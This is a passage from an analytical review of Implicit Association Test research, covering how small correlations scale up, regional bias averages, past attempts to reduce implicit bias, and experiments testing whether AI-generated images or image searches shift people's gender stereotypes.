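Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that small correlations can still have large consequences if a bias affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly. In one example, they suppose that New York police officers' race IAT scores correlate at 0.148 with how unequally they stop Black and White people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the racial difference in stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7 per cent of all stops.

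To illustrate repetition, they imagine that 99 per cent of a majority group and 98 per cent of a minority group get through some evaluation each time they face it. After 25 evaluations, the gap is:

0.99²⁵ − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.78 − 0.60 ≈ 0.17

A difference of one percentage point has grown to 17 points. In a medical trial, aspirin cut heart attacks among male doctors from 2.16 to 1.27 per cent. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.035, but the same reduction among American men aged 50 or over would prevent an estimated total of about 420,000 heart attacks in five years.

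Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that these calculations go far beyond the laboratory evidence and depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". In the aspirin trial, researchers assigned the drug at random, so they knew that it had prevented the heart attacks. No randomised trial has shown that lower IAT scores would make police officers stop people more equally. The police example also requires every officer's score to shift by two standard deviations. With a more realistic shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the same calculation gives about 1,000 stops a year, or 0.6 per cent.

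Kurdi and colleagues give a similar example with a different flaw. They imagine a man and an equally qualified woman competing for each of 5.7 million American job openings. They calculate that if implicit gender bias correlates at 0.10 with hiring decisions, 3.36 million men and 2.34 million women would get the jobs. But the correlation describes differences between managers, not between applicants. If the more biased half of managers choose the man 55 per cent of the time and the less biased half choose him 45 per cent of the time, the correlation is 0.10, yet equal numbers of men and women get jobs. The overall gap depends on what managers do on average, which can't be calculated from the correlation between their scores and their decisions.

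Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek's comparison with American employment law has the same problem. Courts can see a sign of discrimination when a protected group gets a favourable outcome less than 80 per cent as often as another group. A gap of that size can correspond to a correlation of only 0.11, but that correlation is between applicants' group and their success, not between managers' scores and their decisions.

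Schimmack also writes on Replication Index that estimates for the race IAT have fallen, and that nobody has said how low they would have to go before they stopped counting as support for the test. The arithmetic in the argument from large numbers is still correct. A small effect on every hiring decision in a country would matter a great deal if the effect were real.

### Averages for whole regions

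Some of the highest correlations come from comparing places instead of people. In countries with stronger implicit gender stereotypes, eighth-grade girls do worse relative to boys on a standardised test. In parts of the United States with higher average scores on race IATs, police use more lethal force against African Americans. In 2017, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg drew on such findings to propose the "bias of crowds" theory, which holds that implicit bias belongs more to situations than to individuals. In this theory, an IAT score mostly reflects what someone's surroundings bring to mind at the time. That would explain why one person's score changes so much between tests while a region's average can still predict what happens there.

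Regional correlations are hard to interpret, partly because averaging itself raises them. Suppose that only 2 per cent of the variation in both IAT scores and behaviour lies between regions, that the true regional averages correlate at 0.8, and that scores and behaviour are unrelated within each region. With thousands of people per region, the measured averages will correlate at nearly 0.8. Across individuals, the correlation will be 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016, so the regional correlation is almost useless for predicting how a particular person will act.

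Regions also differ in wealth, segregation, schooling and other ways that could affect both test scores and policing. For example, Kurdi and colleagues note that American states with larger Black populations have higher average race bias on the IAT. Behaviour and outcomes may also shape the scores, since people in a country where girls get lower marks in science may pick up the stereotype from those marks. And when the scores come from volunteers on a website, most of the volunteers are not the police officers or teachers whose behaviour researchers want to explain.

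If the bias of crowds theory is right, a short conversation with a chatbot may change little, because the user returns to the same surroundings afterwards. A chatbot that millions of people used every day might become part of those surroundings, but a single-session experiment can't test that.

### Predicting behaviour and changing it

A score can predict behaviour without causing it. *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (2019) criticises a definition by the IAT's developer under which implicit bias mediates discrimination. The IAT measures differences in sorting times, not discrimination, and a single measurement can't show that one thing causes another.

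Suppose managers who score high on a test of how strongly they associate men with engineering hire fewer women. The association may influence their decisions. But some managers may openly believe that men make better engineers, and this belief could both speed up their sorting on the test and guide their hiring. Others may work in departments where nearly all the engineers and applicants are men, which would make the pairing familiar and leave few women to hire. In these last two cases, weakening the association alone would not change whom they hire.

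Kurdi and colleagues suggest that implicit associations affect behaviour indirectly, by shaping people's conscious opinions. In support, they found that IAT scores predicted behaviour better in studies where the scores also agreed more closely with explicit measures. However, we would expect the same pattern if the IAT and the explicit measures both measured a single attitude, because an IAT that measured that attitude well would agree more closely with both people's explicit answers and their behaviour.

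Even if associations influence behaviour, a lower IAT score does not necessarily mean that behaviour has changed, because an AI tool could lower the score without changing the associations. It could make people less cautious or give them a sorting shortcut, much as seeing the answers before an exam raises a student's mark without teaching them the subject. The direct test is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too. Jin and colleagues note that there is little evidence that it does.

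### How much behaviour could change

If we assume that the link is causal, we can estimate how much an AI tool would change behaviour:

change in behaviour = change in score × correlation × share of the correlation that is causal

Changes in score and behaviour are both measured here in standard deviations across people. If the tool moves scores by 0.2 and a correlation of 0.10 between score and behaviour is wholly causal, behaviour moves by 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02. Among managers who choose between a man and a woman and currently pick each half the time, the share of men chosen would rise from 50 to 51 per cent. If a million managers each made one such choice, about 10,000 more men would get the job.

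Detecting a change of 0.02 in behaviour would take about 39,000 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.02², using the sample-size formula for two equal groups). The total of 78,000 is more than twice the number of participants in Kurdi and colleagues' meta-analysis. A study with 390 people per group could detect the shift in scores, but would have only a 6 per cent chance of a significant result for behaviour, compared with 5 per cent if the tool did nothing. If the true change were 0.02, about one in five significant results would point in the wrong direction. A null result for behaviour from such a study would be almost no evidence against an effect that small.

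The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others as they were:

| Assumption | Change in behaviour | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.2, correlation of 0.10, wholly causal | 0.020 | 39,000 |
| Half of the correlation is causal | 0.010 | 157,000 |
| None of it is causal | 0 | No number is enough |
| Correlation of 0.14, as in the 2013 meta-analysis | 0.028 | 20,000 |
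| Correlation of 0.274, as in the 2009 meta-analysis | 0.055 | 5,200 |
| Correlation of 0.37, as in the best-matched studies | 0.074 | 2,900 |
| The AI tool moves scores by 0.5 | 0.050 | 6,300 |
| Half of the variation in scores is noise | 0.040 | 9,800 |

The row on noise corrects for random error in IAT scores, which the basic calculation leaves out. This error can't affect behaviour, but it weakens the correlation between scores and behaviour. If the AI tool changes people's real associations, a calculation based on the observed correlation therefore understates the resulting change in behaviour. With a reliability of 0.5, the correction doubles the expected change.

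Other assumptions are harder to quantify. The calculation assumes that the relation is linear and the same for everyone, and that a shift within one person has the same consequences as a lasting difference between two people. It also assumes that the shift lasts until the person acts. If half of it has faded by then, the change in behaviour halves and the required number of people quadruples.

The calculation also leaves out AI's effects on behaviour that don't involve changed associations, which may matter far more. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, advice that moderately favoured White candidates shifted choices for high-status jobs by 26 percentage points. A study could detect a difference that large with about 50 people per group, each making one choice. Researchers who want to know whether an AI tool makes hiring less fair will therefore usually learn more from measuring whom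 people hire than from their hidden attitudes.

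## What earlier attempts to change implicit bias achieved

Psychologists were trying to lower IAT scores with stories, games, videos and training courses long before people used chatbots, and hundreds of randomised experiments have tested these methods. A claim that ten minutes with an AI tool changed people's implicit bias is more believable if the effect is similar to what these methods achieved, and needs stronger evidence if the effect is much larger or lasts much longer.

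### A contest between 17 methods

In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) held a contest to reduce the preference for White over Black people that most participants show on the race IAT. Research teams submitted 17 methods. To win, a method had to bring the average score closest to zero and take most participants no more than five minutes. The organisers ran four experiments with 17,021 non-Black volunteers from the Project Implicit website, and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of the methods or to a control group that went straight to the tests. Between experiments, teams could revise their method or drop out.

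Eight of the 17 methods lowered scores. The most effective was a second-person story in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. In the last experiment, the average D-score was 0.16 among people who had read the story and 0.42 in the control group. The second most effective method was a simulated game of dodgeball with helpful Black teammates and cheating White opponents.

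The successful methods tended to involve participants personally, or to link Black people with good things and White people with bad ones. One team asked participants to imagine surviving a nuclear war. When the story had mostly Black allies and no White enemies, it did not significantly change implicit bias (d = 0.12). When the team added White villains, the effect rose to 0.73, but it was only 0.21 in the final experiment. Part of any reduction in bias from such a story may come from a worse view of White people rather than a better view of Black people.

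The other nine methods had average effects close to zero. They included a game that rewarded empathy, an imagined friendly meeting with a Black stranger, and a video of a man dancing with people around the world. Writing an essay in favour of equality slightly raised people's bias scores in one experiment. A chatbot that explains why stereotypes are unfair is more like these failed methods than the rescue story.

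In five of the eight successful methods, the researchers told participants to keep the story, the teammates or a phrase such as "Black = Good" in mind while they took the IAT. Participants may therefore have scored lower because they were concentrating on a pairing, not because their associations had changed. The organisers also taught a comparison group to fake the test by slowing down when Black people and bad words shared a key. Faking lowered scores by 0.39, about as much as the better methods did.

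About 29 per cent of the people who began the experiments did not finish, and the dropout rate differed between conditions. That difference weakens the random assignment, because people who disliked a violent story about a White attacker may have been more likely to leave. No method consistently changed the racial preferences that people reported.

### What remained after a few days

*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, the follow-up by Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), tested the eight successful methods and the faking instructions again, this time on students who later returned for a second session. The first experiment had 1,021 participants at two universities, who came back after 3.3 days on average. The second had 5,295 at 17 universities, who came back after 1.9 days. The table gives the reduction in IAT scores compared with the control group, as Cohen's d.

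| Method | 2014 contest | 2016, straight away | 2016, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of a Black rescuer and a White attacker | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Dodgeball with Black teammates | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Practising the IAT with admired Black and hated White people | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Planning to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Responding only when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
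| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Post-nuclear story with Black allies and White enemies | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Seeing Black faces with good words and White faces with bad words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Faking the test | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

With faking excluded, the immediate effects averaged 0.35 in both projects. Few students dropped out of the follow-up, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between conditions, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the similar results in the contest.

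By the second session, no method had a significant effect at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. The delayed effects of the eight genuine methods average 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.15 after allowing for the control group they share. A small lasting effect is possible, but most of the immediate change had disappeared.

In the larger experiment, students who read the rescue story averaged 0.58 before reading it and 0.43 at the second session. But the control group's average also fell, from 0.58 to 0.48, so two-thirds of the apparent improvement was not due to the story.

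Lai and colleagues suggest that the effects faded within about a day, because students who returned sooner did not show larger effects than those who returned later. The exact speed is uncertain because few students returned within a day. In the first experiment, an emailing error let 91 students take the second session within an hour of the first, and another 26 returned within a day, which is only about a dozen students in each of the ten conditions. In the second experiment, the researchers did not send the link to the second session until 24 hours had passed.

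In 2019, Heidi Vuletich and Keith Payne reinterpreted the larger experiment. They found that each campus's average score had returned to its earlier level, while individual students' scores had moved mostly at random rather than returning to where they started. They took this as support for the "bias of crowds" theory, in which scores mainly reflect people's surroundings. However, a noisy test would produce much the same pattern. Scores on the shortened IAT used in this experiment correlated at only 0.25 between the first test and the last, and averaging over a whole campus removes most of that noise.

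### The evidence from 492 studies

Both of those projects concerned race. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants, on topics that included alcohol, food and self-esteem as well as race. All the studies were experiments on associations that people already had.

An ordinary meta-analysis works best when every study compares a treatment with the same kind of control group. Some of these studies compared a method with a neutral task, some compared two methods with each other, and some had three or more groups. The researchers therefore used network meta-analysis, which links studies through the conditions they share. If one method lowers scores by 0.30 compared with a neutral task and another lowers them by 0.10, the first should lower them by 0.20 more than the second, even if no study has compared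 the two directly. This only works if a method has much the same effect whatever it is compared with. A statistical check found no significant problem with that assumption.

In the table, a negative number means the procedure weakened the existing bias compared with a neutral task. The units are almost the same as Cohen's d.

| Procedure | Effect on indirect measures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
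| Giving people a goal that weakens the bias | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Weakening the association directly | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Weakening it indirectly, for example by taking another person's perspective | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Inducing a negative mood | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| Inducing a positive mood | −0.06 | −0.24 to 0.11 |
| Affirming people's values or competence | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.17 |
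| Threatening people's identity | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Strengthening the association indirectly | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Giving people a goal that strengthens the bias | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Strengthening the association directly | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Tiring or distracting people | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |

Experiments can therefore strengthen associations about as much as they weaken them, which matters for claims that AI makes people more biased. However, some of the experiments on goals told people to fake the test, so the largest reduction in the table is partly due to faking.

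Forscher and colleagues estimated that the true effects of similar procedures vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. If effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, the true effect in nearly a quarter of studies that try to weaken an association would be to strengthen it. Some of this variation depends on who takes part. Indirect methods lowered scores by 0.28 among university students but only 0.08 among other people. This may help explain why perspective-taking failed in the contest, whose participants were website volunteers.

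The published effects are probably too large. Smaller, less precise studies reported bigger effects, as we would expect if researchers often left disappointing small studies unpublished or searched their data for significant results. Another test suggested that non-significant results appeared only about 37 per cent as often as they should have. But the effects in published and unpublished studies did not differ significantly, so the cause is unclear.

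The evidence is also narrow. About 82 per cent of the samples consisted entirely of university students. Only 3 per cent received a procedure that lasted more than one session, and fewer than 7 per cent took an indirect test after the first session. In an earlier version of the collection, 22 studies checked for lasting change. Nine found it, seven did not and six had mixed results.

### Whether changes in scores carried over to behaviour

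In the meta-analysis, procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by only 0.10, and those that strengthened or weakened one in other ways had no significant effect on behaviour. Threats, such as the prospect of giving a speech to a panel of judges, changed behaviour by 0.39 but had almost no effect on indirect measures. This shows that behaviour can change with scores on those measures barely changing, although the 0.39 figure comes from only six procedures.

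Forscher and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to test whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing scores on indirect measures. For each of 63 samples, they multiplied the procedure's effect on the indirect measure by the relation between that measure and behaviour. The product should differ from zero if the procedures work this way. It did not differ significantly from zero, either overall or for any single type of procedure. Changes in scores did not explain changes in people's stated attitudes either.

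Even if the procedure changed behaviour by changing scores, the effect on behaviour would be very small. An effect of 0.23 on scores is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11 between receiving the procedure and the score. Scores and behaviour correlated at 0.09 in these studies, so the expected correlation between receiving the procedure and behaviour would be the product of the two, about 0.01. The result is therefore much better evidence against a strong causal link between scores and behaviour than against a weak one.

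The researchers offer four possible explanations for the null result:

- They may have included behaviour that the association should not affect. For example, some studies measured racial attitudes and then donations to children in South African or Colombian slums.
- The procedures may have changed something else as well, which pushed behaviour in the opposite direction.
- The tests may have been too noisy, or the procedures may have changed scores without changing associations.
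- Associations may have little or no causal influence on behaviour. In this view, they are a "scar" that a person's environment leaves behind, and the environment causes the behaviour.

Lai said in a university press release, which Neuroscience News reposted as *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, that the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The scar theory also doesn't explain why scores predict behaviour better for some people and topics than for others. Forscher said in Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, "I don't think this research is ready for application."

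### Training outside the laboratory

In *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (2019), FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues looked for methods that a workplace or hospital could use. They found 30 articles from 2005 to 2015, which tested 47 methods on adults. Thirty-three methods worked at least once. These included seven of the eight that showed people examples contradicting a stereotype, but only four of the 11 that involved raising awareness, taking another group's perspective or imagining contact with it.

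This way of counting is generous. One method in the contest failed in its first two experiments and worked in the next two, so it was counted as a success. The review also lists three intentional strategies for overcoming bias as effective, but one of them is telling participants to fake the IAT. In two other studies, which gave White participants a Black body in virtual reality, implicit bias fell in one and rose in the other. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that they could not identify any reliable method for practical use. By their count, 34 of the methods addressed bias between Black and White people and only one addressed gender, so we know much less about the gender stereotypes that many claims about AI concern.

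Results from medical schools and other university courses are no more encouraging. In *The Implicit Association Test in health professions education*, Sukhera, Wodzinski and colleagues (2019) reviewed activities such as lectures, videos, service projects and meetings with patients. Five of the 15 studies that tested students before and after an activity found a significant change in implicit attitudes. Even those five are weak evidence if they lacked a control group, because retaking the test can by itself lower scores.

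The best-known longer programme is prejudice habit-breaking training, developed by Patricia Devine and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Participants learn about implicit bias and practise strategies such as noticing and replacing stereotypical thoughts, or learning about people as individuals. In a 12-week experiment published in 2012, the trained group had lower race IAT scores than the control group weeks after the training. FitzGerald and colleagues count this study as a success, but they also write, apparently by mistake, that their review contained no longitudinal studies.

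In 2017, Forscher, Devine and others reported a replication with 292 students, more than three times as many as in the original. IAT scores fell in both the trained and untrained groups, so the training had no clear effect on the scores. But trained students became more concerned about discrimination and more likely to see bias as wrong. When the researchers recruited some of the students again two years later, those who had been trained were more likely to object publicly to an online essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. The training may therefore have changed what people do without lowering their implicit bias.

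Newer research has not changed this conclusion. In evaluative conditioning, people repeatedly see something paired with pleasant or unpleasant images or words. Pooled results from studies of this method still show larger effects on immediate tests than on delayed ones, along with some signs of publication bias.

### Slow change in whole populations

Average scores can change a lot over longer periods. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than 7 million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. They reported in 2022 that average implicit bias had fallen by 65 per cent for sexuality, 26 per cent for race and 25 per cent for skin tone. Bias about age, disability and body weight hardly changed.

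A separate analysis covering 2007 to 2018 found that the stereotypes linking men with science or careers, and women with the arts or family, had weakened by 13 to 19 per cent. On the gender-career IAT, where the average score was 0.39, that would be a fall of 0.05 to 0.07. This is a Cohen's d of only about 0.14 to 0.21, after more than a decade of changes in work, family life and the media.

These trends come from different volunteers each year rather than the same people over time. The researchers adjusted for changes in who took the tests, but visitors may also have become more familiar with the IAT or more careful about appearing prejudiced. Still, familiarity alone would not easily explain why the trends for sexuality and age differ so much, since both tests use the same procedure. The results suggest that associations about established groups can change, but they don't show that any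 particular message or product caused the change.

### Why new attitudes change faster

People can acquire an implicit attitude to something unfamiliar within minutes. Forscher and colleagues describe two experiments, with 732 and 621 participants, in which researchers introduced people to new policy proposals and randomly attributed each one to Democrats or Republicans. The attribution changed both implicit and stated attitudes to the proposals. Unlike in the meta-analysis, the change in implicit attitudes accounted for the change in stated ones, both immediately and five days later.

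First impressions of a stranger can also reverse quickly. In a 2015 study by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson, participants read that a man had broken into his neighbours' houses and removed precious things. They then learned that the houses were on fire and the "precious things" were children. Participants' implicit evaluations of him changed from negative to positive.

Results like these are weak evidence about attitudes to women, Black people or the elderly. Participants know only the few facts researchers supply about an invented person, so one more fact can change the meaning of all the others. But participants have met, read about and watched thousands of members of an established group. Suppose, as a simplification, that an association is the average of all the pairings someone has seen. Ten opposite pairings would cancel out ten stereotypical ones, but if the person had seen 10,000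 stereotypical pairings, the same ten would move the average only about 0.2 per cent of the way from that extreme to neutral.

A new attitude to an invented man can also last because people are unlikely to hear about him again outside the laboratory, whereas everyday life keeps reinforcing associations about established groups. People may treat an admired individual as an exception without changing their view of the group.

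The policy experiments worked partly because of this stability. Participants transferred their existing feelings about the two parties to a new plan, without needing to change those feelings. Similarly, a chatbot might quickly give users an implicit attitude to a new brand or an unknown politician, but that would not be evidence that it can change their associations about race or gender.

### What to expect from a brief AI exposure

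The contest is a good starting point because it included the methods that failed. Its 17 entries lowered scores by an average of about 0.17. The meta-analysis gives 0.23 for attempts to weaken an association, but that figure is probably inflated. It is therefore reasonable to expect a Cohen's d of 0.1 to 0.2 from a five- or ten-minute session meant to change an association about an established group. On the gender-career IAT, this is a change of about 0.04 to 0.07 in the average D-score. AI output that only mentions the group in passing should have less effect.

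| Outcome of one short session | Expected effect (Cohen's d) | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| IAT score straight afterwards | 0.1 to 0.2 | More than 0.5 |
| IAT score a day or more later | 0 to 0.1 | More than 0.2 |
| Behaviour, through a changed association | 0.02 or less | Any effect that an ordinary study could detect |

The figure for behaviour again assumes that scores shift by 0.2 and that the correlation of 0.10 is wholly causal. If the shift has faded to 0.06 by the person's next decision, the expected change in behaviour is 0.006, and researchers would need more than 400,000 people per group to detect it.

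We can also use this expectation to interpret a new result. Suppose we start with an expected effect of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about how much the contest entries differed from one another. The best estimate after a new study is an average of the expectation and the result, with each weighted by its precision:

best estimate = (0.15 ÷ 0.2² + observed d ÷ SE²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.2² + 1 ÷ SE²)

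SE is the standard error of the study's result. If a chatbot study with 50 people per group reports an effect of 0.6, its standard error is also about 0.2, so the best estimate is about 0.38, halfway between that result and the estimate from earlier studies. With 400 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the best estimate rises to 0.55. A large, sound study should therefore outweigh most of the earlier record, but a small one should not.

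This expectation doesn't extend to people who use a chatbot every day for years. The meta-analysis included only 17 samples whose training lasted more than one session, and none of those programmes resembled a tool that people consult many times a day. The small effects of daily use might add up to a lasting change, or each might fade before the next.

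## Experiments that tested people's implicit bias after AI output

Few experiments have given people an Implicit Association Test (IAT) after showing them AI output, and all of them showed the output in a single sitting. The fairest comparison is therefore with the effect of one short session, which earlier attempts to change implicit bias suggest is a d of 0.1 to 0.2. The most thorough of the AI experiments used pictures from an image generator.

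### Pictures that follow or reverse a stereotype

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies with 1,881 people in the United States. The researchers told participants they were evaluating a prototype image generator, which didn't exist. Participants picked prompts such as "physicist" from a list, saw four pictures for each and counted how many looked like real photos. The researchers had made all the pictures beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available image generator, so they could control how many women and men each group saw.

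Twelve of the prompts were jobs, six stereotypically men's, such as engineer, mathematician and physicist, and six stereotypically women's, such as nurse, librarian and receptionist. Some participants saw only pictures that matched the stereotype. Others saw only pictures that reversed it (counter-stereotypic output), so all their physicists were women and all their nurses were men. A balanced group saw two women and two men for each job. Everyone in these three groups saw 24 women and 24 men, so any difference between the groups must come from who was doing which job.

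A neutral-AI control group used the same fake generator but saw only pictures of objects, such as books, phones and a DVD. The second study also had a test-only control group, which took the tests without seeing any pictures.

Everyone then took an IAT on gender and brilliance. It compares people's speed at sorting words when men share a key with brilliance ("genius", "brainiac") and women with friendliness ("outgoing", "chatty") to their speed when the pairs are swapped. A higher D-score means a stronger link between men and brilliance. The test contained no pictures or job titles, which made it harder for participants to sort the words using what they had seen in the pictures. However, the counter-stereotypic group had seen male nurses as well as female physicists, so a lower score could mean that women now seemed more brilliant, that men now seemed friendlier, or both.

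The table gives the results. A positive d means less bias than in the group that saw only objects.

| Study | Pictures | People | Mean D-score | Cohen's d | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects only | 168 | 0.20 | | | |
| 1 | All stereotypical | 163 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.27 | 0.626 |
| 1 | Mostly stereotypical | 165 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.34 | 0.239 |
| 1 | Balanced | 170 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.14 | 0.526 |
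| 1 | Counter-stereotypic | 167 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Objects only | 174 | 0.15 | | | |
| 2 | None (test only) | 177 | 0.18 | −0.09 | −0.30 to 0.12 | 0.406 |
| 2 | Counter-stereotypic | 172 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.34 | 0.246 |
| 3 | Objects only | 172 | 0.14 | | | |
| 3 | Balanced | 181 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.13 | 0.437 |
| 3 | Counter-stereotypic | 172 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.14 | 0.486 |

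Sim and colleagues call the D-scores "d scores" and also use d for Cohen's d, so their figures are easy to mix up. The 0.29 in Study 1 is Cohen's d, which corresponds to an average D-score only 0.10 lower.

### Whether stereotyped output makes people more biased

When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for 100 pictures of each job without mentioning gender, at least three-quarters of the pictures for every job showed the stereotypical gender. Software labelled only 2 per cent of the pictured software developers as women, although women make up about 20 per cent of those in the United States.

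But looking at such pictures did not raise people's scores. The group that saw only stereotypical pictures and the group that saw a mixture closer to the generator's usual output both scored slightly lower than the group that saw objects. The intervals make an increase of more than 0.16 unlikely for the first group and more than 0.09 unlikely for the second. Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis gives an increase of 0.21 for laboratory procedures that strengthen an association directly, so the pictures probably had a smaller effect than those procedures, though they may still have had a very small one.

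Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief look at stereotypical pictures may not add to a bias that is already strong. The short exposure is a good reason to expect little effect, because 48 pictures are few compared with everything a person has already seen. The strength of the existing bias is a weaker reason, because scores had plenty of room to rise. The groups that saw objects averaged between 0.14 and 0.20, about half or less of the 0.39 that visitors to Project Implicit's website averaged on gender and career.

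Without the group that saw objects, readers might have concluded that stereotyped AI pictures make people more biased, because the mean was 0.18 after stereotypical pictures and 0.10 after counter-stereotypic ones, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.03).

In a similar experiment with text, Kiritchenko and colleagues found that people who read stereotypes with non-committal replies did not score significantly differently on the IAT from people who read only about neutral topics.

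The main evidence for an increase in implicit bias comes from image search rather than generated pictures. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, report a preregistered experiment from March 2022 in which 423 Americans searched Google. In one group, each participant searched for pictures of 22 occupations and uploaded one for each. A second group did the same with descriptions from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After every search, participants in all three groups moved a slider to show which gender they associated with an occupation. At the end they took an IAT that pairs men with science and women with the liberal arts.

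The average D-score was 0.11 higher after image searches than in the control group (p = 0.005). If scores varied about as much as on other gender IATs, that is a Cohen's d of about 0.3. The image group scored 0.05 higher than the text group (p = 0.09), and the text group scored 0.06 higher than the control group (p = 0.24), but neither difference was significant. The IAT results therefore suggest that image searches raised scores, but they don't show that images did so more than text. The experiment was mainly about comparing images with text, and the sliders gave much clearer evidence that images had the larger effect.

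Participants took the IAT again three days later. Only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group, which Guilbeault and colleagues take as a sign of "enduring effects". The article gives this result in one sentence, without the size of the difference. The result also doesn't show whether the image and text groups differed from each other. An effect that lasted three days would be unusual, since none of the eight methods that Lai and colleagues retested had a significant effect after two to four days.

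Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT results "suggestive", mention the debate about the test's reliability, and note that IAT scores varied more than slider ratings between this experiment and a similar one they had run earlier. A Stanford University news story is less cautious. It reports that people's bias intensified on both the slider and the IAT when they searched for images rather than text, and quotes Guilbeault saying of the three-day result, "It's not a flash in the pan." The story doesn't mention that the difference between images and text on the IAT was not significant.

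Several things could explain why image searches raised scores when generated pictures did not. Guilbeault's participants spent about 35 minutes on the experiment, chose the pictures themselves and stated a gender for each job right after finding a picture, so in effect they practised linking jobs with genders. Sim's participants only judged whether pictures looked real. Guilbeault's IAT, on science and the liberal arts, was also more closely related to the occupations people had searched for than Sim's test, on brilliance and friendliness, was to pictures of physicists and nurses. The increase after image searches may also be partly luck, because an experiment with about 140 people per group can easily overestimate a small effect.

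### Three attempts to weaken a stereotype

Sim and colleagues' first study is fairly good evidence that counter-stereotypic pictures lower scores. The researchers compared four groups with the one that saw objects, which makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. But the p-value of 0.009 is still below 0.05 when multiplied by four to allow for this.

In the second study, the difference from the group that saw objects (books and phones) shrank to 0.13 and was not significant. The counter-stereotypic group scored lower than the test-only group, but the difference was barely significant (d = 0.21, p = 0.049). That comparison is also less informative, because the test-only group saw no pictures and took part in an eight-minute study instead of a fifteen-minute one, so the groups differed in more than whether they saw reversed stereotypes. The gap in D-scores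 was 0.07, and the group that saw objects already scored 0.03 lower than the test-only group.

This last difference was not significant, but its interval is too wide to confirm Sim and colleagues' conclusion that using the generator had no effect by itself. Given that interval, looking at pictures of objects could have lowered scores by as much as 0.30 or raised them by as much as 0.12.

In the third study, the counter-stereotypic group scored slightly higher than the group that saw objects, and the same as the balanced group. In Study 1, those last two groups were 0.12 apart.

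Since all three studies compared counter-stereotypic pictures with pictures of objects, we can pool the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled d = (0.29 ÷ SE₁² + 0.13 ÷ SE₂² − 0.08 ÷ SE₃²) ÷ (1 ÷ SE₁² + 1 ÷ SE₂² + 1 ÷ SE₃²)

The three standard errors are all about 0.11, so the pooled estimate is close to a plain average. The pooled d is 0.11 (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.23, p ≈ 0.08), equivalent to a fall of about 0.04 in the average D-score. This is close to what we would expect from a short session, based on earlier research, but it is also compatible with no effect.

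This calculation assumes that the true effect was the same in all three studies. If it was, the results would differ this much by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. Allowing the true effect to differ between studies gives the same estimate of 0.11 but a wider interval, from −0.10 to 0.32.

Even 0.11 may be too high. The researchers repeated this comparison because it had shown an effect in Study 1, so that study's result is probably an overestimate. Studies 2 and 3 don't have this problem, and together they give a d of only 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

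The studies were also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. Detecting a d of 0.11 takes about 1,300 people per group, by the sample-size formula for two equal groups. Each study had about 170 per group, and so had roughly a 17 per cent chance of a significant result. All three together had just over 510 per group, which raises the chance to about 42 per cent. Sim and colleagues had planned for a d of 0.30, citing Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis, although the average effect it reports for weakening an association is smaller.

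Even if the correlation of about 0.10 between scores and behaviour were entirely causal, a shift this small would change behaviour by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

### How the article presents the failed replication

Sim and colleagues say that the effect "failed to replicate in Study 3" and that they are unsure why. They note that they ran this study in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, when there was a lot of news about diversity programmes and AI. Participants who were exhausted or had stopped paying attention might have responded less to the pictures.

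This is possible, but the article presents no measure of exhaustion or exposure to news that would test it. It also doesn't explain why the effect had already shrunk by more than half in Study 2. A small true effect, overestimated in Study 1 and underestimated in Study 3, would account for all three results even if the news had no effect.

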